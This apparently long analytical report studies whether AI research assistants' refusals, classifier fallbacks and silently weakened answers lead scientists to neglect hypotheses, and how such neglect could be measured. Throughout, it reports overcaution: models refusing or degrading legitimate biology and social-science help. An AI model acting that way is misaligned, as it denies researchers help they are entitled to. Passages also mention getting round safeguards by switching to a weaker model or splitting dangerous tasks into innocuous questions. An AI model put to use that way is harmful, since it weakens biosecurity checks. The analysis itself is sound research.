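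For established topics, *k* is probably small, because older papers remain in the literature. Suppose a topic has produced the same number of papers every year for 20 years, and output then falls by 9% for five years. Its literature would be only 1.8% smaller than it would have been without the drop. A topic that started during those five years would have no older papers to offset the drop, so its literature would be 9% smaller. New hypotheses are therefore the most exposed to this kind of feedback.

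The burden could also fall mainly on researchers outside well-connected institutions. Several people in the forum discussion said they could not get OpenAI's trusted access because they paid for their own accounts. The virologist in Taiwan said their university had no institutional account and no budget for one. The first poster, writing about scientists in Brazil, worried that the restrictions would add to shortages of equipment and software. A doctoral student in the United States, whose laboratory also uses Claude and Gemini, reported being limited in half of their work.

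Unequal access can make the overall fall larger than an estimate based on averages. Suppose half of a topic's researchers are well connected and half are not, and 60% of each group rely on AI.

| Group | Drop in work without help | Share with no substitute | Fall in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| Less connected | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.4% |

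Both factors have the same averages as in the first example, but the decline is 11.4% instead of 9% because the people who depend most on the tools are also the least able to replace them. Nearly all of the decline comes from the less connected group. This matters for a disease such as Lassa fever, which mostly affects West Africa and whose virus is a select agent in the United States. The scientists with the most reason to study it may be the least likely to have special access to an American model.

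Cheap open-weight models weaken this argument. A researcher who can't get trusted access can still pay a few cents for a DeepSeek report, and in Quick's test the DeepSeek report was as good as any other.

### The case that no neglect results

Established specialists learn what to study from their field rather than from a chatbot. A virologist who has worked on enteroviruses for 15 years knows the open questions, reviews other people's papers and hears about new ideas at conferences. Many specialists also use several AI tools. The doctoral student on OpenAI's forum said that most people find two or more work better than one. This is an anecdote, but it fits with how much the models differ. On this view, both *d* and *s* are close to zero. If each were 0.1, the fall would be 0.6%, too small for anyone to notice.

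Avoidance by the tools could even attract researchers to a topic. If AI helps thousands of scientists crowd into the same data-rich problems, an ambitious scientist has a reason to look for one where fewer competitors have good AI help. Few would need to switch to offset the avoidance. If a topic receives 2% of a field's effort, a 9% fall in work on that topic removes only 0.18% of the field's total. About one in 540 researchers from the rest of the field could make up for it by moving in.

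But incentives may favor problems that AI tools handle well. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish far more and are cited far more often, which gives young researchers who want jobs a reason to choose such problems. Moving into virology also takes training, permits and a suitable laboratory, and newcomers would face the same refusals as everyone else.

The argument from expertise is convincing for established specialists, but less so for doctoral students choosing a first project. If avoidance mainly affected students' choices, a field could keep all its specialists and most of its output for years while fewer people trained to replace them.

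## When is it right for an assistant to hold back?

An assistant's caution could be justified if it prevents a catastrophe, even if some legitimate research is lost. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers were debating when to hold back knowledge before scientists had AI assistants. Their arguments strongly support caution about weapons, but give much weaker support to caution about ideas that people merely find objectionable.

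### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea. For example, knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough for a capable team to work out the details. Even public information can be hazardous if someone draws attention to it. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and pointing out the most promising ones shortens the search. A research assistant could do this using only published papers, since scientists use it to find and rank promising ideas.

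Even when information is hazardous, Bostrom writes, "the best response is no response" in many cases, because information does so much good. Suppression can also backfire, as when Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also counts some neglect as a hazard. If a subject attracts cranks, able scientists may avoid it to protect their reputations, and society loses the research. He suggests that the best reason for uncompromising free inquiry may be that norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions could destroy them.

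*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests judging information by how much it adds to what is already widely available, and by whom it helps. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. Publishing an easy fact makes little difference to a sophisticated state programme that can rediscover it, but it can help less capable attackers who might never have worked it out.

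### Why a sensible filter blocks mostly honest people

Suppose a developer can't tell apart the people who send a certain request, so it must help all of them or none. Let *p* be the probability that a user means harm, *H* the harm that the answer would add, and *B* the benefit that an honest user would lose without it. Blocking does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose one in a million users making a request intends harm. Answering that user would add ten million units of harm, while blocking an honest user would lose one unit of benefit. Each blocked request then prevents 10 units of expected harm and loses just under 1 unit of expected benefit, so the developer should block the request, even though 999,999 of every million people blocked are honest. Complaints from honest scientists therefore can't show on their own that a filter is too strict.

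Different assumptions can reverse the result.

| Situation | Expected harm prevented | Expected benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1 | Block |
| 95% of the harm would happen anyway | 0.5 | 1 | Help |
| Blocked work includes defences | 10 | 21 | Help |
| One user in 100 million means harm | 0.1 | 1 | Help |

If attackers can get the answer elsewhere, a refusal prevents little harm. Gounder reports that when Claude refused to help with the chikungunya grant application, the group sent the request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. Someone planning an attack will probably spend an extra day searching. Honest users can look elsewhere too, which reduces what they lose, but they have less reason to persist, and a doctoral student may just choose another question.

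The benefit of 21 is based on the assumption that one honest request in 100,000 contributes to a vaccine or other defence worth two million units, which adds 20 units to the average request. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which caution hindered work on such a defence. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence in case someone used it as a weapon. This also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

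Nobody knows the value of *p*, and in the original example the better choice changes when *p* is about one in ten million. A conversation reveals little about intent. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that he would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence about the country. Trusted access programmes can check some of this. If vetting makes misuse a hundred times rarer, the same calculation that justifies blocking the public also justifies helping vetted scientists.

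Lewis and colleagues usually treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a severe hazard does more harm than overestimating it. That reasoning works only if the worst case is bad enough to outweigh the everyday losses from caution.

### Weapons and ordinary dual-use biology

Helping to make a dangerous virus resistant to vaccines is the case closest to the original example. Such a virus could kill millions of people, and the few honest scientists who need this help could apply for trusted access. Even Clark and colleagues, many of whom worry about growing censorship in science, accept that it may be reasonable to weigh the harms before publishing work that demonstrably increases the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war.

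In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Lewis and colleagues suggest that publishing such a result needs a stronger justification than publishing the botulinum toxin sequence, because the toxin is more suited to terrorism than to causing a global catastrophe. But some experts thought the mousepox paper had also helped with defense, by showing that a vaccine alone was not enough and prompting work on smallpox drugs.

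Most dual-use biology probably adds much less to what an attacker could already do. If the answer in the example added 10,000 units of harm instead of ten million, and nothing else changed, blocking it would prevent 0.01 units of expected harm and lose 1 unit of benefit.

A developer that can't separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones has to consider what share of requests is dangerous. If 1% are dangerous, blocking every request prevents about 0.11 units of harm per request, far less than the benefit lost. If 20% are dangerous, it prevents about 2 units, and blocking everything becomes the better choice. The risk of catastrophe therefore supports precise safeguards more strongly than broad ones. Attackers complicate this by splitting a dangerous task into ordinary-looking questions, which raises the harm that an ordinary answer could add.

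### Hypotheses that could hurt disadvantaged people

A hypothesis about inherited differences between groups doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so restraint needs a different justification. In the chapter *Unacceptable Images*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher rejects the idea that moral concerns should play no part in choosing what to investigate. A later chapter of the same book sets out conditions under which scientists ought to leave a question alone.

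Kitcher imagines a society where people once believed, and some still believe, that a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to certain roles. Evidence for that belief would revive it and make life worse for the group, for instance by ending social programmes, while evidence against it would change little. The question is also so hard that the evidence will probably be inconclusive, and people will overrate it. A careful judge would give the belief about a 50% chance of being true, but most people would think it almost certain. The group can therefore expect the research to bring harm and no real benefit, so Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to pursue it. He suspects that some research on sex and race differences meets these conditions.

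One objection is that similar reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher replies that people were biased against Galileo's and Darwin's conclusions because they contradicted what nearly everyone believed. Claims of natural inequality, he argues, contradict what people say in public but match what many of them think in private. To address the worry that exceptions to free inquiry would multiply, he proposes giving free inquiry the benefit of any doubt.

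*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) argues that some of Kitcher's key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* answers him by citing the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that free criticism lets a research community overcome its biases. Kitcher himself describes how painstaking work exposed the lack of evidence for a series of theories of inequality, starting with nineteenth-century skull measurement. This history partly supports Longino, though the theories had already won wide acceptance by the time they were corrected.

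Kitcher's argument also depends on forecasts of how society will react, and he admits that confirming them would take a lot of sociological work. Clark and colleagues say that few studies have checked whether fears about controversial research come true. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, 1,865 American adults consistently overestimated how harmfully other people would react to controversial findings in behavioural science, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They also underestimated helpful reactions. This weakens Kitcher's forecasts but doesn't refute them, because the study does not show what would happen to social programmes over decades.

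In a 39-author article, Clark and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments, in which scientists would predict the harms of controversial research and later compare their predictions with what happened. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science*, Clark recalls that some of the group thought censoring science was sometimes best for society, while others thought it probably never was.

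The expected-harm test gives no clear answer for these hypotheses. The harm would build up through many people's attitudes and political decisions. No single answer from an assistant could kill millions, so a one-in-a-million chance of misuse would not justify blocking one. If one user in ten would misuse an answer, blocking it would make sense only if each misuse did more than nine times as much harm as blocking would do to each honest user. Nobody appears to have measured either harm.

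Even if Kitcher is right that scientists should avoid some research, his argument doesn't support a filter. He opposes a ban because it would suggest that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and he expects withdrawing public funds to backfire in the same way. An assistant that refused to discuss a hypothesis could give that impression to everyone who asked. Explaining why the evidence is inconclusive could instead bring people's beliefs closer to it, and so reduce the harm that worries Kitcher.

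The philosopher Janet Kourany proposes that researchers try egalitarian explanations first, according to *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research* (Silk, 2019). Someone comparing domestic violence in Black and white communities, for example, would look at poverty and racism, and consider race itself only if those explanations failed. An assistant that followed this rule would never have to refuse a question. But it would always put non-egalitarian hypotheses last, and scientists with a long backlog might never test them.

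### Who should set the limits?

AI companies currently set most of the limits on their own models. They know best what the models can do, they can spot suspicious patterns across many conversations, and they are largely free to decide what to sell. But nobody chose them to decide what research society should give up. Wintermute and colleagues take the wide variation in refusal rates as a sign that developers disagree about how much research value to give up for safety.

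A cautious company also can't make its competitors cautious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes 20 countries that each decide whether to cool the planet with aerosols. Nineteen decline, but one goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls. If ten AI developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of help was safe to offer, there would be a 65% chance that at least one offered it.

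A state can bind every company in its territory, and an elected government has a better claim to weigh public safety against research. Governments can also decline to fund research. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a policy released in July bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Taxpayers can reasonably refuse to fund such work, and scientists can still seek private money. Congress would have to approve any law covering privately funded research, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) explains.

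Governments also find it difficult to define forbidden work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a change in US rules from a limited list of pathogens to a test of the research's potential consequences. The new test can cover hazards missing from the list, but it is less clear and harder to apply. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Huxiu reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 over possible gain-of-function work. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. A government that can read full research proposals may therefore make the same kind of mistake as a safety classifier.

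Scientists are the best judges of what a result adds to existing knowledge, but they have careers and fields to protect. Bostrom outlines one approach that would bring in outsiders, because scholars tend to think their own field deserves support. Some scientists also deny that the decision to hold back is theirs. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines the common view that scientists may decide what to research without weighing the morality of its likely uses.

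Expert advice doesn't always settle a dispute. In 2011, two teams found that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, and an advisory board told the US government that journals should not publish their papers. A moratorium and many high-level meetings followed, but Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

For weapons-relevant biology, it is probably best for the state to set the limits with advice from scientists, and for companies to apply them. The state has a much weaker claim to limit socially controversial hypotheses, because politicians may object to research for reasons that have little to do with harm, as they did with the NIH grants in 2003.

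The United States does not yet have such an arrangement for AI. The July policy creates a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology but does not call for a ban on using it in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards. For now, companies consult federal officials about these risks voluntarily.

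## How could neglect be measured?

Neglected hypotheses leave few papers to count, so anyone measuring neglect has to work out what scientists would otherwise have studied. In *Absences*, Frickel (2014) asks "How does one study what is not there?" and offers ten methodological considerations. In *Absence and Presence in Science*, Gaudet (2014) discusses several of these that would also apply to AI tools.

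The most useful way to measure neglect is to treat an absence as a relation, in which a hypothesis is missing from one place and present in another. For example, patients might discuss an idea that a research assistant never proposes. In an example from Gaudet, a map of a laboratory director's contacts contained no commercial partners, and interviews with people in the laboratory confirmed the gap. *Mapping knowledge investments in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Frickel, 2009) assessed regulators by mapping where they had invested in knowledge, and such a map also shows where they had not.

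Frickel also wants researchers to explain what causes an absence and to compare several cases. Gaudet cautions that a study of absences can create new ones. For example, an audit of protein-design requests can't show whether an assistant avoids hypotheses about social groups, but a reader might take a good result as reassurance about both topics.

### Ignored genes

Research on neglected genes is a good model, because biologists have a list of human genes that doesn't depend on how many papers have been written about each one. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compared the attention each gene had received with independent signs of its importance. One sign was that people rarely carry mutations that disable the gene, which suggests the body needs it. Another was that genome-wide scans had linked the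 gene to a human trait.

The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show these signs, but they had received about 13 times as much attention. Importance can't be converted exactly into a number of papers, but it doesn't explain a gap that large on its own. Much of the explanation is historical, as the 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Fifteen features, such as a gene's length and how much of its protein is present in cells, predicted the number of papers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Researchers had long suspected that these features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

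Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, then looked for the step at which obscure genes drop out of research. Experiments might rarely pick them up, authors might leave them out of their papers, or later researchers might not follow them up. Experiments in 148 studies of gene activity had flagged 18,295 genes, many of them obscure. The studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of the flagged genes, and those were much better studied than the rest. Later papers citing these studies named 692 of the flagged genes, which were again well studied. Most of the loss therefore happened between finishing an experiment and writing it up.

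Richardson and colleagues also checked whether papers on less-studied genes get fewer citations, a concern that might lead authors to avoid those genes. Across biomedicine, such papers have tended to get more citations since 2001. For papers reporting the large experiments, the choice of genes made little difference to citations.

This approach is limited because a gene can appear in an abstract without anyone having investigated it, as *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* notes. The same paper found that researchers had mostly ignored genes flagged by genome-wide COVID-19 data unless the genes were already well studied, but it could not yet determine how important each gene was. The results also depend on how importance is measured. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* measured a gene's importance by its activity in the brain, which would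 miss a gene that matters mainly in the liver.

To find neglect caused by AI, researchers would similarly need a list of hypotheses that doesn't depend on the tools, a sign of merit that doesn't depend on popularity, and records of which hypotheses disappear at each step. No complete list of hypotheses exists, so each available method relies on a substitute.

### Matched-prompt audits

The value of a matched-prompt audit depends on how well the requests match. For RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues checked that their benign, borderline and dual-use requests were about equally long and that no technical keyword appeared in only one of the three tiers.

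Their judges graded answers on a five-step scale, from full help through partial help, deflection and open refusal to no usable response. Nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with dual-use requests, which a simple count of refusals would not show. However, the scale gives its top grade to any complete, confident answer, even a mediocre one. Specialists would also need to rate the scientific quality of each answer without knowing which model or version wrote it. They would need to rate about 390 answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a drop in average quality of a fifth of a standard deviation.

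Detecting that one type of hypothesis has become rarer takes more. Suppose a team asks two versions of an assistant why one strain of a virus infects cells faster. The first version suggests tighter binding to the cell's surface in 10% of its outputs, and the second in 7%. The number of outputs needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

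Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,350 outputs per version.

A model can easily generate that many outputs, but specialists would have a lot to read. Rarer hypotheses require far more outputs. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.7%, the same proportional drop, the team would need about 14,700 outputs per version. A small audit that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

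The formula also assumes the outputs are independent. If the team gets its 1,350 outputs by asking 50 questions 27 times each, answers to the same question will resemble one another. Even if those answers have a correlation of only 0.05, the team would need 2.3 times as many outputs, or about 3,100. A similar problem arises when only a few models represent a company. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The uncertainty range was 15 to 30 when they allowed for similar responses to the same request, but 6 to 78 when they allowed for each model's tendency to behave consistently.

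The hardest part is making sure that the subjects being compared differ only in the sensitive feature. In the RefusalBench set that includes the *Staphylococcus* toxin, the human protein is EGFR, which cancer researchers have studied heavily. A weaker answer about the toxin could reflect caution or just a smaller literature. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that models were substantially more accurate on well-studied genes than on little-studied ones. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, models ranked genes higher as possible causes of a disease when the genes had more entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants. The order of the genes in the prompt also affected the ranking. A fair audit would therefore match subjects on how much scientists have published about them and shuffle the order of any list.

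Comparing two models can reveal a bias even when nobody knows the right answer. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had models score the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to those about surveys, patients and students. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics, including machine learning. Real differences in quality could explain one model's scores but not both, so at least one of the models must be biased.

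Thelwall's result also shows that a bias may not run in the expected direction. The safety-trained model did not mark down work on viruses when it graded published papers, though it might be more cautious when proposing new virus experiments.

A well-designed matched-prompt audit can establish that a tool treats two subjects differently. It can't show whether scientists then change their plans.

### Coverage audits

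A coverage audit can start from an open question, whereas a matched-prompt audit requires someone to choose the sensitive subject in advance. Before the test, the team labels each hypothesis on an independent reference list as sensitive or ordinary. It then asks the tool the question several times, and specialists match the answers to the list. If the tool covers 80% of the ordinary hypotheses but only 60% of equally well-supported sensitive ones, it is probably omitting some because they are sensitive.

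The result depends heavily on who wrote the list. Experts know the evidence best, but they may share their field's taboos. For example, American alcohol researchers might have left out controlled drinking. People outside a field can point out what it overlooks, as residents near refineries did with short spikes in pollution, but their lists may also include ideas with little support.

Funders' lists are convenient because they already exist. The NIH has a programme that identifies promising genes for Alzheimer's treatments, and Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of these genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on the disease. A team could check a research assistant for the same neglect by asking it for Alzheimer's targets and counting how many of the neglected genes it mentions.

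Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many hypotheses both leave out. Suppose researchers list 60 plausible hypotheses about a disease, patients list 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The researchers listed 30 of the patients' 50, or 60%. If they also listed 60% of all plausible hypotheses, the total is 100. The two lists contain 80 different hypotheses, so about 20 are on neither. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, by counting how many marked animals they catch a second time. The estimate will be too low if both groups avoid the same subjects, which is quite likely when a subject is taboo.

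*Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* includes a coverage check of a real research tool. The researchers built an AI agent to extract links between genes and diseases from abstracts, then compared its output with GenCC, a database of such links. The agent recovered 95.7% of the links that GenCC rates as definitive. It also found 1,961 strong links that were not in GenCC, some of which may reflect gaps in the database rather than mistakes by the agent.

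This is encouraging for well-documented knowledge, but it was an easy test of neglect. The researchers told the agent to extract every link, whereas a scientist who asks for a few promising hypotheses lets the tool choose which ones to offer. They also reported a single overall figure. If 5% of the links had been sensitive and the agent had missed 40% of those, that figure would have dropped by only two percentage points and still looked excellent.

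### Backtests

Reference lists contain ideas that people consider plausible, some of which are wrong. Backtests use later discoveries instead. A team gives the tool only the literature up to a certain date, asks it for hypotheses, and checks how many of the findings that scientists confirmed after that date appear among its hypotheses. To look for avoidance, the team would score sensitive and ordinary findings separately.

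A backtest is valid only if the tool has no information about discoveries made after the chosen date. Cutting off its search results at that date is fairly easy, but the model's training data may include later discoveries. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, their training data runs to June 2026. A valid backtest of Fable 5.1 in December 2026 could use only about five months of discoveries, and scientists confirm few findings that quickly. An older model would allow a test over a longer period, but its safeguards would be out of date.

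*The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* describes something close to a backtest, in which models ranked the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms and did as well as specialised tools or better. A test based on the dates of ClinVar entries suggested that the models' performance did not depend on what they might have seen in training. The same design could test whether models avoid certain hypotheses on a more sensitive subject than rare diseases.

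A small number of findings would limit such a test. If a tool anticipated 30 of 100 ordinary findings (30%) and 12 of 60 sensitive ones (20%), the gap could easily be due to chance.

A more basic weakness is that the answer key comes from research that scientists have done. If they avoided a hypothesis, nobody confirmed it, and leaving it out doesn't lower a tool's score. A tool that neglected every hypothesis scientists have neglected could still get a high score. Backtests are best at showing that a tool would have missed sensitive discoveries that people made anyway, and they can't reveal hypotheses that both people and tools neglect.

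### Before-and-after comparisons

Audits and backtests measure tools, so researchers who want to find out whether science has changed have to look at what scientists do. They can start with a safeguard change that has a known date, such as Anthropic's relaxation of Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August 2026. A team would choose topics that the change affects, match them with similar topics it doesn't affect, and compare the number of papers on each group before and after the change. The team should choose the topics before looking at the results, or it may pick ones whose paper counts happened to fall.

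Suppose a company tightens its safeguards and papers on an affected topic go from 200 a year to 190, while papers on the matched topics go from 1,000 to 1,100. If the affected topic had also grown by 10%, it would have produced 220 papers. The relative shortfall is

1 − (190 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,100 ÷ 1,000) = 1 − 0.95 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The count fell by only 5%, so most of the shortfall comes from growth in other topics. If these topics made up the whole field and the tools caused the entire shift, *R* for the affected topic would be about 0.88, because its share of papers fell from 16.7% to 14.7%.

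Chance could produce a result like this, because the number of papers on a topic varies from year to year anyway. If the counts vary only as much as random events do, the 95% range for the true effect runs from a shortfall of 30% to a gain of 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% shortfall, the team would need about 890 papers a year on the affected topic instead of 200, and proportionally more on the matched topics. Detecting a 9% shortfall, as in the earlier example, would require about 2,100. Many sensitive topics have far fewer papers, so a real decline could go undetected for years.

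A shortfall that isn't due to chance could still have causes other than the safeguards:

- Papers appear long after the work begins. Many of those published in the first year after a change report research that scientists planned before it, so an early fall probably has another cause and a real effect may not show up yet.
- Funding may have changed at about the same time. The US ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, for example, came between Fable 5's launch and the August update.
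- Interest in a pathogen often fades after an outbreak, whatever AI tools do.
- Authors may change their wording, as the NIH grantees did, so that a keyword search misses their work.
- The matched topics may have grown because of a new instrument or a popular new dataset.
- The affected topic may already have been growing more slowly. If it had been growing by 2% a year, the expected number of papers would be 204, and the shortfall would be only 7%.

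Several earlier years of data would help with the last problem. Grant applications, registered studies and preprints would show a change in plans sooner than journal articles do. Researchers could also follow Frickel's advice to compare cases by studying several safeguard changes, made by different companies at different times. If work on a topic declined after each tightening and recovered after each loosening, it would be much less likely that these shifts merely coincided with changes in funding. If the safeguards were the cause, the decline should also be largest among researchers who rely most on the restricted tools.

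The method has detected larger changes, such as the shortfall in American stem-cell research after 2001 and the growth in research on little-known proteins after AlphaFold. But Fable's near-total block on biology lasted two months, far less than the years-long US stem-cell policy, and researchers could switch to another model in the meantime. A count of papers is therefore unlikely to show any effect of the block.

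### Weaker help that nobody announces

When a model's answers are degraded silently, outsiders have no notices to count and no start date for a before-and-after comparison. A matched-prompt audit could show that answers on one subject are weaker, but auditors would struggle to tell whether the weakness was deliberate. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how hard detection would be. One thought a determined organisation would work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model at full strength could tell a weakened answer from its best answer. The second argument is stronger for a scientist with one unusual question, who has little to compare the answer with. An organisation that can send thousands of varied requests has a better chance of detecting the degradation.

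The most direct way to measure neglect is to compare the public model with an unrestricted version of the same model. Both would answer the same questions, and judges would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the judges consistently prefer the unrestricted version's answers on sensitive subjects but not on ordinary ones, the difficulty of the subject can't explain the gap. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are well suited to this test because they differ only in their safeguards.

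Outsiders mostly can't make the comparison. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and published a score that blended the two models. A blended score shows customers what to expect overall, but it hides how much the fallback lowers performance on the affected questions.

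Anthropic can test both versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes their scores as broadly comparable where Fable's classifiers don't trigger, with Fable scoring about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and the biology fallback, Opus 5, on a range of life-science tasks:

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
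| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Analysing gene activity across a tissue slice | 77.6% | 72.5% |
| Designing protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% |
| Extending a protocol in new directions | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| Data puzzles that human experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% |

On these tasks, a biologist who falls back to Opus 5 would lose the most on troubleshooting and nothing on the last two. This suggests a smaller loss than Anthropic's June comparison of hypotheses did, although that test involved different models and a different kind of work. The scores don't include Fable 5.1, so they don't show how often its safeguards trigger on each task. They also can't show whether a model leaves out sensitive hypotheses, because these tasks don't ask for a range of ideas.

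Anthropic already runs a test closer to what is needed. An AI investigator puts models through simulated conversations, and an AI judge scores them on several measures, including important omissions and evasiveness on controversial topics. Anthropic ran about 720 of these scenarios on Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and fallbacks on, and on Mythos 5.1 with most of its classifiers on but no fallback. The published comparison covered misbehaviour, and Anthropic found that falling back to other models made the overall results slightly worse, because those models are less well behaved. The same setup could compare research help, preferably with human specialists as judges, because the AI judge was another Claude model and might miss an omission that it would make itself.

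Even a perfect comparison of Fable and Mythos would miss part of the problem. The two share their safety training and training data, so any hypothesis that these suppress would be missing from both. Each kind of caution needs its own comparison:

| Versions compared | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Same model with strict and relaxed safeguards | The effect of classifiers, fallback and hidden limits |
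| Same model with and without safety training | Hedging and omissions that the model learned |
| Models trained on filtered and unfiltered data | Knowledge that filtering removed |

Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of its model without safeguards. It gives some outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training so they can assess dangerous abilities. Those evaluators could also ask both versions for hypotheses on sensitive and ordinary subjects. Other developers could allow the same test. OpenAI, for example, has let SecureBio test a model with its biological classifiers switched off.

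## Would institutions notice?

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know why one bat virus infects human cells and a close relative doesn't. The student asks Claude Fable 5.2 for hypotheses, but the question is rerouted to a fallback model, Opus 5, and the answers look unpromising. The student chooses a project on human genes instead. Several institutions keep records of this student's work, but none of those records would show both that the question was rerouted and that the student dropped it.

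### What each institution can see

| Institution | What it can see | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Flagged requests, fallbacks, complaints | What the user did next, and hypotheses the model never offered |
| University | Contracts, user accounts, bills | Most individual questions, and any use of private accounts |
| Funder | Proposals and funded projects | Proposals that nobody wrote |
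| Journal | Submissions and statements about AI use | Abandoned studies, refusals, sources a tool left out |
| Government tester | A model's behaviour in tests | Everyday use, and models the developer doesn't share |
| Patient or advocacy group | Questions that matter to its members and have no answer | Whether AI tools contributed to the gap |

Developers have the most direct evidence. Anthropic could count the student's fallback and others like it, but it can't tell from its logs whether the student gave up, asked a colleague or tried another model. Old conversations may also be gone by the time anyone looks. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models, for safety monitoring. That may be long enough to investigate suspected misuse, but years can pass between when a researcher drops an idea and when the paper would have appeared. To study neglect, a developer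 would have to save counts of blocked requests by subject.

A university that joins a trusted access programme takes on duties that mainly concern misuse. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to confirm that someone in charge of insider threats also oversees use of the programme. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The university probably has nobody assigned to notice when researchers give up on the model.

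Universities could soon hold better records of the questions that AI assistants block. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated safety monitoring on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. A university that used it could study the blocked questions, with its researchers' consent, without needing data from the developer.

Funders can count the proposals they receive on each topic, but not the ones researchers decided against writing. Outsiders see even less, because public databases such as the NIH's list funded projects. A fall in applications would be hard to spot. If a funder normally gets 40 applications a year on a topic, chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about six, while a 9% fall would remove only three or four.

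Funders, though, can ask scientists what they decided not to do, which a log doesn't show. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in the company's programme of free Claude credits for scientists. A foundation in the programme could ask the researchers it supports whether they had dropped a question after getting poor help with it.

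Journals mostly ask about the help that authors received. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended that authors disclose whether and how they used AI. An author can follow a rule like that without mentioning a refusal or a paper that an assistant left out. "We used Claude Fable 5.2 to search the literature" would be honest even if Opus 5 had answered every question about viruses.

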